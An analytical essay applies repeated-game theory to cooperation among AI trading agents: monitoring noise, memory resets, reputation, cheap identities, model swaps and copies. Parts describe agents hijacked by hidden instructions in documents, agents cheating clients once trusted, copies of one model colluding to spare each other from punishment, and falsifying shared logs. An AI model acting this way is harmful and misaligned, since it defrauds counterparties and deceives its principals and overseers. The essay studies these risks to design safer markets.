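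For AI agents, ε includes hijackings as well as honest mistakes. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent reads, and the agent may then send bad data even though its principal wanted to cooperate. If hijackings raise ε from 0.1 to 0.2 while q stays at 0.5, the threshold for δ rises from 0.77 to 0.91. At ε = 0.25, the strategy stops working. Forgiving every apparent hijacking isn't safe, because a firm could then disguise deliberate defection as an attack. Punishing hijacked agents gives their principals a reason to secure them, but it interrupts cooperation needlessly when no precaution would have stopped the attack.

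### Knowing whom to punish

The quality report in this example shows that something went wrong but not who did it, so any punishment falls on both agents. Separate reports would allow a less wasteful penalty. Suppose the report on each agent is bad with probability 0.1 if that agent cooperated and 0.5 if it defected, and that an agent with a bad report pays the other 2.5. Defecting raises the expected fine by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, which cancels the gain from defecting. Agents that cooperate sometimes pay fines too, but the other agent receives the money, so false alarms cause no overall loss and both average the full 2. If refusing to pay ends cooperation for good, the agents are willing to pay as long as δ is at least about 0.71, which is less patience than they need without attribution.

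Levine and colleagues give two conditions that signals must meet for a folk theorem. The first, individual full rank, lets players detect deviations. It requires each of a player's actions to produce a pattern of signals that the player could not imitate by mixing its other actions. The second, pairwise full rank, lets them tell who deviated. It extends the requirement to the actions of any two players taken together, so that a deviation by one does not look like a deviation by the other. Patient players can then punish a suspect by shifting payoffs from it to the others instead of reducing the total. A single quality report that is equally likely to be bad whichever agent defects meets the first condition but not the second.

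This failure can cause a permanent loss of efficiency. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, describe earlier work by Radner, Myerson and Maskin on a partnership that succeeds or fails each round, with a probability that depends on the partners' total effort. Even the best equilibria in this partnership fall short of full efficiency by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as the partners become more patient.

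Sannikov and Skrzypacz also describe a real cartel that had this problem. The producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to collude by setting a target price and watching whether the market price stayed there. Prices fell, and European executives blamed the American firm ADM. An ADM executive replied that one could "point a lot of fingers". ADM was in fact overproducing, but the others could not prove this from the price alone. The cartel then had a trade association collect monthly output figures from each company. From these figures it could identify any company that had sold more than its share, and that company had to compensate those that had sold less by buying lysine from them.

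With AI agents, bad data has more possible sources: an instance's error, the principal's instructions, an outside tool or the provider's model. Blaming the model would implicate every other agent that runs on it. A firm may be able to clear itself by showing a partner its agent's tool calls, but doing so may reveal business secrets.

### When each agent sees something different

Now suppose there is no shared report. Each agent judges the data it receives, does not share its verdict, and is wrong with probability 0.1. Grim trigger then fails, and *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2023) explains why it would fail even if errors were much rarer.

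Suppose firm B's agent judges the first batch to be bad. If firm A's agent is following grim trigger, it must have cooperated in the first round, so B's agent concludes that its verdict is mistaken. A's agent has probably judged B's data to be good and is about to cooperate again. Punishing it would permanently end cooperation over an error, so B's agent does better to ignore the verdict. But if agents ignore first-round verdicts, A's agent can defect in that round unpunished, and the plan fails. A public report avoids this problem because, after a bad one, B's agent knows that A's agent has seen it too and is about to defect, so defecting is the best reply whatever caused the report.

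Jehiel and Samuelson cite a theorem by Matsushima that generalises this argument. If private signals are independent, players don't randomise, and they act the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about what others have seen, then the only equilibria repeat a stage-game equilibrium in every round. Later work restored cooperation by dropping one or another of these assumptions. If the signals are nearly public, a player who sees a bad one can expect the others to have seen it too. If players sometimes defect at random from the start, a bad signal is evidence of a defection.

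Another solution is to keep each agent indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so that its beliefs about what the other saw don't matter. In the running example, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each agent cooperates in the first round and after every good verdict, but only with probability 0.31 after a bad one. Cooperating now rather than defecting raises the chance that the partner cooperates next round by 0.8 × 0.69, or about 0.56. This adds 0.9 × 2 × 0.56, or about 1, to the agent's expected discounted payoff, which offsets the 1 it gives up by cooperating. Both agents average about 1.88 without having to guess what the other saw. With this error rate, the method works whenever δ is at least 0.625.

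The weakness of this equilibrium is that no agent has a reason to prefer its equilibrium strategy. An indifferent agent would do equally well by cooperating after a bad verdict with probability 0 or 1, but then its partner would no longer be indifferent. Reinforcement learning would not keep the agent's probability of cooperating at 0.31, because every other probability gives it the same payoff.

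Jehiel and Samuelson propose a different basis for cooperation, which relies on players having a slightly wrong model of each other. Before playing, the players consult a record of other people's past games that lists actions but not private signals. They sort the histories into those with no defection and those with at least one, and work out how often people cooperated after each kind. In a small illustration, people cooperated 5 times out of 8 after histories with no defection and 1 time in 4 after the others. The players infer that defecting would make their partner much less cooperative, as if the partner could see their actions directly. They therefore overestimate how closely the partner's behaviour follows their actions, which can sustain cooperation. A language model that learned about bargaining from transcripts might form similar expectations, but this would have to be tested.

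Agents could also publish their verdicts, which would make monitoring public if everyone told the truth. But an agent might accuse an innocent partner if it expected a reward for helping to punish. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies this problem among players who can see and talk to only their neighbours in a network. After a deviation, the players spread the offender's name, punish the offender and then reward those who followed the plan. Their messages carry random authentication keys. Neighbours can also catch some liars by timing, for example when a player claims to know of a deviation before the news could have reached that player.

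With these tools, patient players can sustain every feasible payoff above the minmax, under the usual dimension condition, if the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one player leaves all the others connected. If it is not, the folk theorem can fail, because one player may control the only route by which news of a deviation could travel. Many systems of AI agents have this weakness. When several agents communicate only through an orchestrator, which assigns their tasks and passes on their messages, removing the orchestrator disconnects all the others. The orchestrator could therefore misreport one agent's actions to another.

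### Trading patience against information

Better monitoring can make up for impatience, and patience for poor monitoring, but only within limits. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove that in every Nash equilibrium, and for every possible departure from it,

deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The deviation gain is a player's average gain per round from the departure, with later rounds discounted. Payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff fluctuates in equilibrium. Detectability measures how much the departure changes the probabilities of the signals. It is the average of the squared proportional changes in those probabilities, weighted by the signals' equilibrium probabilities. In the noisy running example, one agent's defection raises the probability of a bad report from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers that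 of a good report from 0.9 to 0.5. The proportional changes are 4 and about −0.44, so detectability is 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.2, or about 1.78.

The bound rests on the fact that a threat deters only if future payoffs depend on the signals. The more weakly the signals respond to a departure, the more future payoffs must vary with them. This variation must also come soon, because discounting shrinks later payoffs. A plan can attach a very large reward to one round's signal, but that leaves less to motivate good behaviour in other rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore bound a player's average incentives over the whole game instead of the incentives in each round, which gives a much tighter limit for patient players.

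They apply the bound to a prisoner's dilemma with the running example's payoffs, each reduced by 1. Each player's action generates its own report, which is correct with probability π. If π is 0.51, barely better than a coin toss, the bound implies that the players never both cooperate unless δ is above 0.996. If π is 0.6, δ must be above about 0.71. The bound is much less informative when monitoring is good. At π = 0.9, it requires only that δ be above about 0.05, far below the 1/2 that grim trigger needs even with perfect monitoring.

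When monitoring is poor, the bound is close to the limit of what is possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a near-converse for public signals that include a separate report on each player. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, and no signal is too rare, players can reach almost any feasible payoff that improves on the stage-game equilibria. The key quantity is therefore the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ. Lowering π from 0.6 to 0.55 halves the report's advantage over a coin toss but cuts detectability to about a quarter. To keep the ratio the same, 1 − δ must fall to about a quarter of its value, so the agents need to expect roughly four times as many rounds together.

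The upper bound applies however the signals are distributed among the players, because Sugaya and Wolitzky prove it for a hypothetical game in which a neutral mediator collects every signal and privately recommends actions to each player. A better protocol for sharing what agents already know therefore cannot exceed the bound. Exceeding it requires new information, for instance from firms disclosing logs they previously kept private.

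### Why faster play can hurt

More frequent trading raises δ per round, which always makes cooperation easier when monitoring is perfect but may not when monitoring is noisy, because shorter rounds also reveal less about what happened in them. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes three changes that are equivalent under perfect monitoring but have different effects under imperfect monitoring: lower interest rates, shorter rounds and quicker reporting of accumulated information.

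A lot depends on whether the signal is bad news or good news. Suppose the agents trade once a week and judge each other by customer complaints. The chance of a complaint in a week is 10 per cent if both cooperate and 50 per cent if one defects. If they trade a hundred times a week instead, these chances fall to about 0.1 and 0.7 per cent per round. The noisy grim trigger still works for patient agents because the chance of a complaint when one defects (q) is more than twice the chance when both cooperate (ε).

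Now suppose they judge each other by customer praise, and a week without praise counts as a bad report. The chance of a bad report in a week is again 10 per cent if both cooperate and 50 per cent if one defects. In a hundredth of a week, praise is nearly always absent, so the chance of a bad report is about 97.7 per cent if both cooperate and 99.3 per cent if one defects. That puts q far below 2ε, and the strategy fails at every δ, even though a whole week contains as much information as before.

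Agents that trade a hundred times a week could still judge each week as a whole, but only if they don't see praise as it comes in. An agent that saw praise on Monday would know it had passed that week's review and could defect for the rest of the week. A platform could prevent this by publishing quality scores once a week instead of continuously.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz study two firms that see a noisy market price. They find that the firms cannot sustain cooperation above the stage-game equilibrium if information arrives continuously without sudden events, the firms can react quickly, and the price depends only on their total output. When rounds are short, the firms must use tiny, noisy price movements to decide whether to start a price war. They start so many by mistake that the losses wipe out the gains from colluding. Payments between the firms don't help, because the price doesn't show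 which of them overproduced. In one example, anyone could tell from the price at any moment whether the firms were colluding, but the firms still could not sustain collusion. Profits were highest when rounds were of intermediate length.

Frequent interaction does not undermine cooperation by itself. In *Informational Requirements for Cooperation*, an earlier version of their work, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) consider sudden events that give separate information about each player. In that case, their bound on cooperation doesn't depend on how often the players interact. They explain that Pearce and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about good news because they studied a single shared signal and equilibria that always treat both players alike. Agents that trade every second therefore especially need signals that identify who did what.

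Some experimental evidence suggests that noise removes the benefit of speed. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people play a repeated market game with noisy price information and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. Reacting quickly did not make collusion easier, although it would be expected to with perfect monitoring.

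### How much memory cooperation needs

The standard models, including Sugaya and Wolitzky's, assume that players remember everything they have done and seen. An AI instance does not remember everything if its operator clears its context between sessions, but players can sustain cooperation with much less memory.

With perfect monitoring, one round of memory is enough for a version of grim trigger. The agents cooperate in the first round and afterwards only if both cooperated in the previous round. After a single defection, both defect in every later round, because each round of defection triggers the next. The threshold for δ is still 1/2. An n-round punishment needs a memory of n rounds, since the agents must be able to tell when they have completed it. Folk theorems for perfect monitoring still hold when strategies can depend on only a limited number of past rounds, although some payoffs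 require a longer memory than others. The strategy with the 0.31 probability also needs only the latest verdict.

Short memory does more damage when signals are noisy, because agents cannot combine signals from many rounds. Suppose that each round's report on an agent is bad with probability 0.1 if it cooperates and 0.5 if it defects, and that its partner punishes it only after six or more bad reports in 20 rounds. An agent that always cooperates is then punished about 1 per cent of the time, and one that always defects about 98 per cent of the time. A partner that remembers only the latest report cannot run this test. Even if the partner remembers all 20 reports, the agent must not learn its score during the 20 rounds, or it will defect once it is sure to pass or fail.

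Memory resets at known times can eliminate cooperation. Suppose both agents lose all their memory after every tenth exchange. Their actions in one session of ten exchanges can't depend on what happened in an earlier one, so each session is a separate game with a known end. Both agents therefore defect throughout, even if their principals expect to trade for decades.

Each instance can prevent this by leaving its successor a short note of whether both agents cooperated in the last exchange. The one-round grim trigger then continues across the reset. An instance that cares about its principal's payoff has no reason to falsify this note. If it defected and wrote that both had cooperated, its successor would cooperate with a partner that was about to punish it, and would get 0 instead of 1. But a firm that could erase its agent's defection from a log the partner relies on would escape punishment.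 A shared record therefore needs protection against changes by either side, even if it contains only the outcome of the latest exchange.

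## Identities that can be dropped and replaced

Even a tamper-proof record deters an agent only if the agent has to keep the identity attached to it. Suppose firm A's agent sends unchecked data and everyone on the trading platform can read about it. If firm A can open a new account for free, its agent can return the next day with an empty record, and partners who cooperate with newcomers will cooperate with it again. Dropping an identity with a bad record and returning as a newcomer is called whitewashing. Cooperation is still possible when agents can do this, but honest newcomers are worse off.

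### Fixed names and free names

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculate how large that payment has to be. In their model, a large population of agents splits into random pairs each round, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma once. Each payoff is 1 less than in the running example, so that example's numbers carry over. After each round, a share α of the agents leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives, so an agent expects to play 1/α rounds. Agents don't know in advance which round will be their last. They value all rounds equally, so 1 − α takes the place of δ.

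A public history records whom each identifier met and what both sides did. Before any round, an agent may switch to a new identifier at no cost, and other agents then cannot tell it from a real newcomer.

If identifiers were fixed, a mild rule would be enough to sustain cooperation. Agents cooperate with newcomers and with veterans that followed the rule in the previous round, and defect against veterans that broke it. An offender clears its record by cooperating while it is punished. Breaking the rule gains an agent 1 now, but in the next round, if it is still there (probability 1 − α), it gets 0 instead of 2. The rule therefore deters defection if 2(1 − α) ≥ 1, or α ≤ 1/2. One round of punishment is enough here, though it never was with mutual defection, because the offender gets less when it cooperates and its partner defects than when both defect.

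The rule also works well when agents make mistakes, since only the agent at fault suffers. Let welfare be 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects. Friedman and Resnick show that if each agent takes the wrong action with probability ε, welfare is at least 1 − 2ε for ε below 0.1 and α below 0.3.

This rule fails when agents can freely replace their identifiers. An agent can defect, change its identifier and meet a cooperating partner again in the next round, so it gets a payoff of 3 in every round while the honest agents get 2 or less.

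One response is for all agents to defect forever once anyone has defected. Taking a new name then offers no escape, because newcomers suffer the same punishment. A defector gains 1 and loses 1 in each later round of its life, so this also works for α up to 1/2, and welfare is 1 as long as nobody errs. But in a population of 1,000 agents that each err once in 1,000 rounds, the chance that cooperation survives ten rounds is less than 1 in 20,000. One hijacked agent would also end it. Limiting the punishment to a fixed number of rounds doesn't help in a large population, because someone errs in almost every round, so the punishment hardly ever stops.

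### Paying dues

Agents can reward good records instead of punishing bad ones. Under the rule Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", a newcomer cooperates when it meets a veteran in good standing, and the veteran defects with probability d. A public random draw decides whether the veteran defects. Two veterans cooperate when they meet, as do two newcomers. An agent that breaks these rules can expect only defection under its old name, so it takes a new one and starts again as a newcomer.

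The probability d must be just high enough to deter this. A defector gains 1. With probability 1 − α it is still present in the next round, now as a newcomer. If it meets a veteran that collects dues, it gets 0 instead of 2. If it meets another newcomer, it loses the chance to collect dues itself and gets 2 instead of 3. The expected loss is (1 − α) × d × [2(1 − α) + α], and setting this equal to 1 gives

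d = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

Each time a veteran collects dues, the pair gets 3 in total instead of 4. In any round, an agent is a veteran facing a newcomer with probability α(1 − α), so the average loss is α(1 − α)d, which equals α/(2 − α). Ignoring rare errors, welfare is therefore 1 − α/(2 − α).

| Share replaced each round (α) | Chance that a veteran collects dues (d) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.995 |
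| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.947 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.889 |

The loss is small when agents live long because each owes dues only once. At α = 0.1, a newcomer loses about 1.05 on average in its first round and recovers half of that later by collecting dues from others. The net loss of about 0.53 is spread over an expected ten rounds.

Dues can take forms other than cheating, such as having to go first in a trade. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and traders of playing cards who expected partners without a reputation to post their cards first. An AI agent with a new account could likewise have to pay before delivery, and sometimes lose the money.

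Friedman and Resnick prove that no rule does significantly better than dues in a large population with a small but fixed rate of errors, even though dues seem unfair to newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Any defector can return as a newcomer, so veterans must on average expect sufficiently higher payoffs than newcomers do. Dues, in which veterans defect against cooperating newcomers, are the least wasteful way to create this gap. Compared with mutual cooperation, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1. If both defected, the newcomer would lose only 1, but the pair would lose 2. Starting newcomers on low stakes is also less efficient than dues, because it wastes value that dues would transfer to veterans.

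A rule could also require dues from newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected. In a small group, this would spare many newcomers. In a large group, somebody defects by mistake in nearly every round, and one deliberate defection barely changes the total that everyone sees. The treatment of newcomers therefore cannot depend much on what any one agent did.

The theorem covers α below 0.3. The dues rule itself stops working at an α of about 0.38, where d reaches 1 and veterans cannot collect dues any more often. When α is above 1/2, even fixed identifiers cannot sustain universal cooperation. An agent then expects to play fewer than two rounds, and defecting in all of them gives a total payoff of at least 2 + 1/α, compared with 2/α for cooperating.

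The folk theorem does not apply to agents that get a new identity for every task. If a task involves one exchange with a stranger, every agent is a newcomer in every exchange. There are no established agents to benefit when newcomers accept worse terms, and a newcomer that accepted them would have no later rounds in which to gain from it. This holds even if the firm behind the agents operates for decades, because no identity lasts long enough to build a record of good conduct.

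### Distrusting strangers is not enough

Dues work because agents treat a good record better than no record. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang show that being wary of strangers doesn't achieve this by itself in populations where successful strategies spread. They consider a tit-for-tat player that cooperates with a stranger only with probability p. With the running example's payoffs, two such players average 1 + p per round with each other. A whitewasher, which always defects and changes its name after every exchange, averages 1 + 2p against them. Whitewashers therefore invade unless p is 0, in which case nobody ever cooperates.

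Sharing records works better. In Feldman and Chuang's second model, players help those whose last recorded action was helpful and help strangers with probability p. These players can drive out whitewashers, but only if p is below 1/2, and a low p leaves many honest players without help. The exact threshold shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it depends on the assumption that half of these players start with a good record. The records also don't distinguish refusing to help a whitewasher from refusing to help an honest player, so a player who turns away whitewashers damages its own record. Friedman and Resnick's histories avoid this problem because they show whom each agent met. A platform that wants agents to be wary of newcomers therefore has to record the partner's standing along with the action.

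*Endogenous Reputation Formation* (Kamei, 2015) found that free anonymity lowered cooperation among people. Subjects in groups of four played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds on average, with random pairs in each round. In some treatments, players could hide their identification number before an exchange, and the computer then did not record their choice. When hiding was free, many players hid, those who hid defected more often, and cooperation fell. When hiding carried a small fee, almost everyone showed their number, and cooperation returned to about the level seen when numbers were always visible.

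This failure is striking because the setting was easier than Friedman and Resnick's. Players who hid appeared as anonymous, not as newcomers, and the groups had no newcomers, so everyone could have refused to cooperate with anonymous partners without hurting honest players. Partners did defect more often against players who hid, but many players kept hiding.

### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

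In Friedman and Resnick's model, a veteran gains no more from defecting than a newcomer does. But in many markets a good record brings larger orders, so an agent with a better reputation can also steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines when this temptation outweighs the fear of losing the reputation. Its focus is AI agents that sell services through blockchain registries, where a new identity can be cheap.

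An agent's record in the model consists of an average score and a measure of how much evidence supports that score. Together these determine x, the volume of business that clients entrust to the agent. In each round the agent can work honestly for a fee f per unit of volume and choose how much to spend on quality, or it can cheat and keep a fraction θ of everything entrusted to it, where θ is larger than f. After cheating, it pays a restart cost k and continues with a poor record, which brings in only a small volume.

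If records change very slowly, an honest agent keeps its present volume, and honesty is worth fx/(1 − δ). Let W be the value of starting again from the poor record. Reputation alone then fails to deter cheating when

θx − k + δW > fx/(1 − δ).

Both sides grow with x. The left side grows faster if θ(1 − δ) > f, which means the agent can steal more from one extra unit of volume than it would earn from all the future fees on that unit. In that case, a better reputation makes cheating *more* attractive. With the values in Gatta and colleagues' simulations, θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06, this happens when δ is below about 0.91.

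The formula gives the following results for those values, if the largest possible volume is 1 and a restarted agent gets 0.01:

| | Restarting costs 0.05 | Restarting is free |
|---|---|---|
| **δ = 0.9** | Cheats if its volume is above 0.45 | Cheats at any volume |
| **δ = 0.95** | Never cheats | Cheats if its volume is below 0.27 |

At a discount factor (δ) of 0.95 with free restarts, established agents are reliable and newcomers are not, which makes dues necessary. At a δ of 0.9 with costly restarts, newcomers are the reliable ones. An agent behaves well while it is small and cheats once clients trust it with large enough orders, so the client placing the largest order cannot rely on a long clean record.

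These results depend on each agent's record barely changing from round to round. Under that condition, a restarted agent never rebuilds its business, and an honest one has no reason to spend on quality, because the spending wouldn't improve its score. Gatta and colleagues also solve the model numerically for faster updating. The formula is almost exact when each round's result has a weight of 0.1 per cent in the record, but it becomes less accurate as the weight rises towards 20 per cent. The temptation to cheat may then rise with reputation in some ranges and fall in others.

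A more basic limitation is that the clients don't think ahead. Their order volume follows the agent's record mechanically, whereas a client who knew that an agent would cheat above 0.45 would keep its orders below that. The model therefore describes how an agent would treat naive clients. Gatta and colleagues also don't check it against real market data.

One of their findings seems to contradict Friedman and Resnick. Agents generally have less reason to cheat if cheating forces them to restart under a new name than if they keep the old name with a damaged score, because the damaged score is still quite good. If each round's result has a weight of 1 per cent, one theft lowers the score by at most 1 per cent, and the score still reflects the agent's long record. Friedman and Resnick's agents react with full force to the latest offence, so an offender is better off with a new name. An agent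 that can choose will take the milder penalty. A platform therefore gains little from making new names expensive, or from lowering scores sharply after a large theft, unless it does both.

### The same name with another agent behind it

An agent's record can also lose its value while its name stays the same. An operator may replace the model behind the agent, or the agent may pass to a new principal, and the old record then describes conduct under the previous model or principal.

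Some designers want an agent to keep its name when its model is replaced. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a continuing body of identity, memory and code. Its operator may replace both the model and the harness, which is the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. This suits a user who wants an unfinished task completed. But a trading partner needs to predict the agent's behaviour from its name, and the paper treats whether that is possible as a separate question.

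*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's behaviour changes when its underlying model is replaced. The researchers gave three open-weight models the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant and the same memories of having resisted pressure to cut corners. They then ran each model several times through 96 workplace scenarios in which someone pressed it to break a rule. The 5,760 runs included some without the description and memories. When given both, Gemma followed the rule in 97.1 per cent of cases, DeepSeek in 94.5 per cent and GLM in 93.8 per cent. Replacing GLM with DeepSeek, or the reverse, made no significant difference, but swaps involving Gemma did.

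Violations more than double between Gemma and GLM, from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent, but a partner that judged by results alone would need a few hundred exchanges to notice the difference. Asking the agent wouldn't help, since every model professed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. Adding an instruction to stay true to the documented identity had no significant effect. However, the gap between Gemma and DeepSeek was only just significant, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for making several comparisons. Obeying office rules in multiple-choice scenarios also differs from cooperating with a trading partner.

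Memory may not carry over intact either. Kang and colleagues describe an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which records in a fixed format survived a change of model, but with condensed notes in ordinary language, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the change. This suggests that a fixed entry, such as "both cooperated", is a better record to leave the new model than a summary in the old model's own words.

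In the running example, unannounced changes do limited harm if partners notice defections at once. Suppose firm B's agent plays grim trigger, and in each round there is a probability r that firm A's agent has silently switched to a model that always defects. When this happens, B's agent loses one round's cooperation and then defects from the next round on. It is willing to cooperate until then if 2δ(1 − r)² ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9, this holds for r up to about 0.25, or one switch every four rounds on average, which is far more often than any firm replaces its models. The danger is greater when a good record brings larger orders, because the first exchange after the switch may be the largest so far.

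A change of principal can be just as hard to see. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the owner can also replace the file that describes the agent's services. Ratings are tied to the token's number, so a new owner takes over the old owner's ratings. Transfers are common on some platforms. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. This looks like a platform giving identities to its users rather than fraud, but it shows that the party that registers an identity often isn't the one that uses it.

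Partners could treat an agent as a newcomer whenever it announces a change of model or owner, but they would then have to charge it dues again. If 1 per cent of agents leave each round and 10 per cent of the rest change models, newcomers make up about 11 per cent of the population instead of 1 per cent, and welfare under the dues rule falls from 0.995 to 0.942. Operators would also have a reason to hide updates, or to delay those that make their agents safer. The similar results for GLM and DeepSeek suggest a less wasteful policy: test the new model on the kinds of decision behind the record, and reset the record only if the model chooses differently.

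## Copies and shared models

Firm A can also run many copies of its agent at once. Copies cost almost nothing to make, and they all share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. With copies, a cheat can have spare names ready before its current one gets a bad reputation, whereas whitewashing replaces the name only afterwards. Copying can also make agents from different firms behave alike.

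### One controller behind many names

Suppose 101 accounts supply data on a platform, and firm A secretly runs k of them. A customer that catches an account defecting drops it for good and picks another at random. As in the running example, defecting gains the account 1 at once, and losing the customer costs it 1 in every later round. But with probability ρ = (k − 1)/100 the customer moves to another of firm A's accounts, and the firm loses nothing. Its expected loss is (1 − ρ)δ/(1 − δ), so the threat deters it only if

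δ ≥ 1/(2 − ρ).

| Accounts run by firm A | Chance of keeping the customer (ρ) | Lowest δ that deters defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 91 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 101 | 1 | None |

Even if every other customer also abandons the offending account, firm A loses only that account's share of its business. Such accounts, which look independent but have the same controller, are called Sybil identities.

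People who run many agents may already be common. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is almost 90 agents per person. A partner that can't tell which agents share an owner can't punish that owner properly, even though running many agents isn't an attack in itself.

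Sybil identities also weaken the dues required of newcomers. If agents can choose their partners, a new copy can hand its dues to an older copy run by the same controller. The older copy gains whatever the new one loses, and if the exchange is a sham, nothing of value is at stake. The new copy soon has a good record, and the controller has given up almost nothing to get it.

Owners can fake reviews in the same way. On the ERC-8004 registries, an agent's owner can't rate it, but can open another account and rate it from there. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at about 5.5 cents on the Ethereum blockchain and less than half a cent on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base. They flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base for coordinated Sybil behaviour. Without the flagged reviews,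 15.8, 77.9 and 86.8 per cent of the rated agents on the three chains, respectively, had no valid feedback left. The standard's specification warns against averaging the scores of all reviewers, but no systems for rating the reviewers exist yet.

Giving newcomers little influence only partly protects a system against an agent that creates many identities. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, gives each new identity a small minimum weight, but acknowledges that enough new identities can outweigh the established ones. If a newcomer counts for a hundredth of an established agent, 10,000 newcomers count for as much as 100 established agents. The aim is a *Sybilproof* system, in which an agent cannot increase the trust placed in it by creating more identities.

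Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to get closer to this in *Anduin* by replacing reviews with payments. They rate a provider by the payment paths that connect it to sellers and buyers in a customer's trusted network. In one version, the rating depends on how much trust can flow along those paths, so fake accounts gain little by paying one another unless genuine buyers also pay them. Using 157 days of records, with 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million, they simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers. Manipulation cost 20 per cent of what those buyers spent in total and was about 23 times harder than under collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers chose. However, a buyer with no payment history has no trusted network.

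*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an attacker without its own copies can compromise other people's agents and act through them, which would defeat even a rule of one credential per principal.

### Defecting together

The folk theorem covers only deviations by a single agent, so copies that would gain nothing by deviating alone may still gain by deviating together. They may deviate together because one controller directs them or because the same weights lead them to the same choice.

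Joint defection doesn't make cooperation harder to sustain when each victim can punish the copy that cheated it. If ten copies cheat ten partners in the same round, they gain a total of 10 in that round and lose 10 in every later round, so the threshold for δ is still 1/2. But Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies ignore joint deviations, so two copies could defect together forever without being punished.

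The danger is greater when copies are supposed to punish each other. Under the mild rule for fixed names, an offender must cooperate while its next partner defects. Suppose 10 per cent of agents leave each round and the public record shows only who cheated in the previous round. Cheating gains an agent 1 but brings an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent does better by cooperating. An independent agent has an incentive to carry out the punishment because it gets 3 instead of 2.

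Suppose a share φ of the agents run on one model, recognise each other and choose as a group. When one of these copies meets another that has cheated, punishing it gives the pair a total payoff of 3, while sparing it gives them 4. The copies therefore do better on average if they all spare each other, even though any single copy would gain by punishing. A copy that cheats an outsider is then punished only if its next partner is also an outsider, so its expected loss is 1.8 × (1 − φ). When φ exceeds about 0.44, this loss is smaller than the gain of 1 from cheating.

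A stricter record would also mark any agent that spares an offender, so that the sparing agent's next partner punishes it. The copies would then need a share of about 89 per cent before they gained by cheating outsiders. A group of copies can therefore exploit a record much more easily if it lists only the original offences.

### When similar agents meet

Similarity can also support cooperation, even when agents meet only once. Suppose two agents in the running example plan to cooperate, and each believes that if it switched to defecting, the other would switch too with probability b. Defecting earns 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2b. Cooperating earns 2, so it is at least as good if b is 1/2 or more. The condition for grim trigger is the same, with patience in place of b.

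Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent *should* reason like this. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, explain that evidential decision theory favours cooperating with a copy, because an agent that cooperates can expect its copy to cooperate too. Causal decision theory favours defecting, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. People rarely face this situation, but software may often meet a copy of itself. Training doesn't reliably make copies cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite evidence that one common kind of reinforcement learner behaves more like a causal reasoner.

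In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to being told how similar another agent is to them. They had nine models play a single round with the running example's payoffs. In the prompt, they told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to its own, that each agent was trying to maximise its own points, and that the other agent had the same information. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and took ten samples for each decision.

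When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, first reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of samples, but fell back to zero cooperation at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

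The condition on b predicts some of this behaviour. Raising the benefit of the other player's cooperation by 3 points lowers the threshold from 50 to 20 per cent, and raising it by 7 points lowers the threshold further. With these larger benefits, three of the five models in the follow-up tests almost always cooperated once the score reached a level between 10 and 30 per cent. The models' written reasoning mostly presented cooperation as the best choice for the model itself. But similarity had a much weaker effect with more than two players, which seriously limits how far the results apply to markets with many agents.

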